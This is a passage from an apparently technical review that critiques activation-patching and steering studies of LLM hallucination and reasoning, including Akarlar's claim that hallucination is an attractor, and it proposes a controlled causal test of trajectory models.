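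On arithmetic, the task average did raise Llama's GSM8K accuracy, from 9% to 32%, but each problem's own direction raised it to 86%. The average contains almost nothing about any one problem, so part of the gain comes from a general change, such as writing out steps. The rest of the gain depends on information about the problem or its answer.

### Is hallucination an attractor?

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) patched hidden states from right runs into wrong ones and from wrong runs into right ones. The study concerns hallucination, where a model states false or invented things, not errors in long reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 61 short prompts 20 times each, and on 27 of them it gave at least two correct answers and at least two hallucinated ones. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for instance, it gave the right answer three times and a wrong one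 17 times.

For eight of these prompts, Akarlar swapped in hidden states at the first generated token.

| Patch | Outcome counted | Best layer | Average of 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated state into a correct run | Hallucinated answer | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct state into a hallucinated run | Correct answer | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Three controls measured how often hallucinated runs became correct for other reasons. The rate was 12.5% with a correct state from another prompt, 12.5% with a state from another hallucinated run, and 10.4% with plain resampling. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

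The controls cover only repair, and damage needs a separate control. Plain resampling gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. A patch that only made the model answer afresh could therefore make up to 90% of correct runs wrong and repair about 10% of hallucinated ones. The measured averages were 68.5% for damage and 16.0% for repair. That gap is smaller, so it can be explained without an attractor.

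The repair rates are also very uncertain because each layer had 24 trials. If the true rate were 16% in every layer, the highest measured rate among the 28 layers would reach 33.3% more than half the time. Akarlar measured the same repair, at layer 20 and the first token, in three series of tests and got 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. This variation weakens the claim that repair takes sustained intervention, which is based on a rise from 12.5% with one patched token to 33.3% with four.

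Damaging a run is usually easier than repairing it, even without an attractor, because a run can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. For example, when Dura and colleagues switched off randomly chosen attention heads, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 66% to 38%. A test for an attractor would instead slightly change the hidden states of a hallucinating run and check whether they return.

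In preliminary work, Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination, and the signal came back within two or three steps. This is closer to the right test, but any false text the model had already written was still in its input, so the model could have rebuilt the signal from that text.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where | Target run |
|---|---|---|---|
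| Yuan and colleagues | One direction, or a whole state | During generation | A new step-by-step solution |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | A whole state | End of the prompt | A direct answer |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | The direction of a state | End of the prompt | A direct answer |
| Akarlar | A whole state | First generated token | A short answer to the same prompt |

Patching a hidden state before a model has generated any of a direct answer can change the first word and everything that follows. Partway through a solution, later tokens can still attend to all the earlier text, which may outweigh one patched state. A state taken from another solution can also conflict with that text, for instance if it comes from a step the current solution hasn't reached.

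The researchers also changed different amounts of information. A whole state can carry the next word, the topic, a partial result or the answer, while a probe's direction carries only what helps to predict success. The direction can therefore be useless for steering even when changing the whole state has a large effect. Steering during a written solution may still work in some cases, as it did on longer problems when Sun and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards an average correct path.

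### A causal test of a trajectory model

A model based on regimes, attractors or an ideal path should predict what happens when researchers move a hidden state. A convincing test would work as follows:

1. Fit the model to traces from one set of problems, and fix the layer, the position and the size of the push before using new problems.
2. For a prefix from a new problem, predict the success probability after the push, such as a rise from 30% to 60%.
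3. Sample rollouts with and without the push, under the same total token limit. With 200 of each, the standard error of the difference is just under 5 percentage points.
4. Repeat the test with random pushes of the same size, states from other problems, and states from other failed attempts at the same problem.
5. Insert the next token from the pushed run into an unpushed one. If success rises just as much, the effect came from the text.
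6. Push promising solutions in the opposite direction, with the same controls.

Varying the size of the push would help test for an attractor. In the landscape with valleys at −1 and 1, a ball pushed from 1 to 0.2 rolls back, but a ball pushed to −0.2 ends up in the other valley. If there is an attractor, small pushes should therefore have no lasting effect, and the outcome should change abruptly once the push exceeds a certain size. If there is no attractor, success may change gradually as the push grows. Researchers would have to test each prefix separately, because the abrupt change could occur at a different push size for each one, and averaging across prefixes could hide it.
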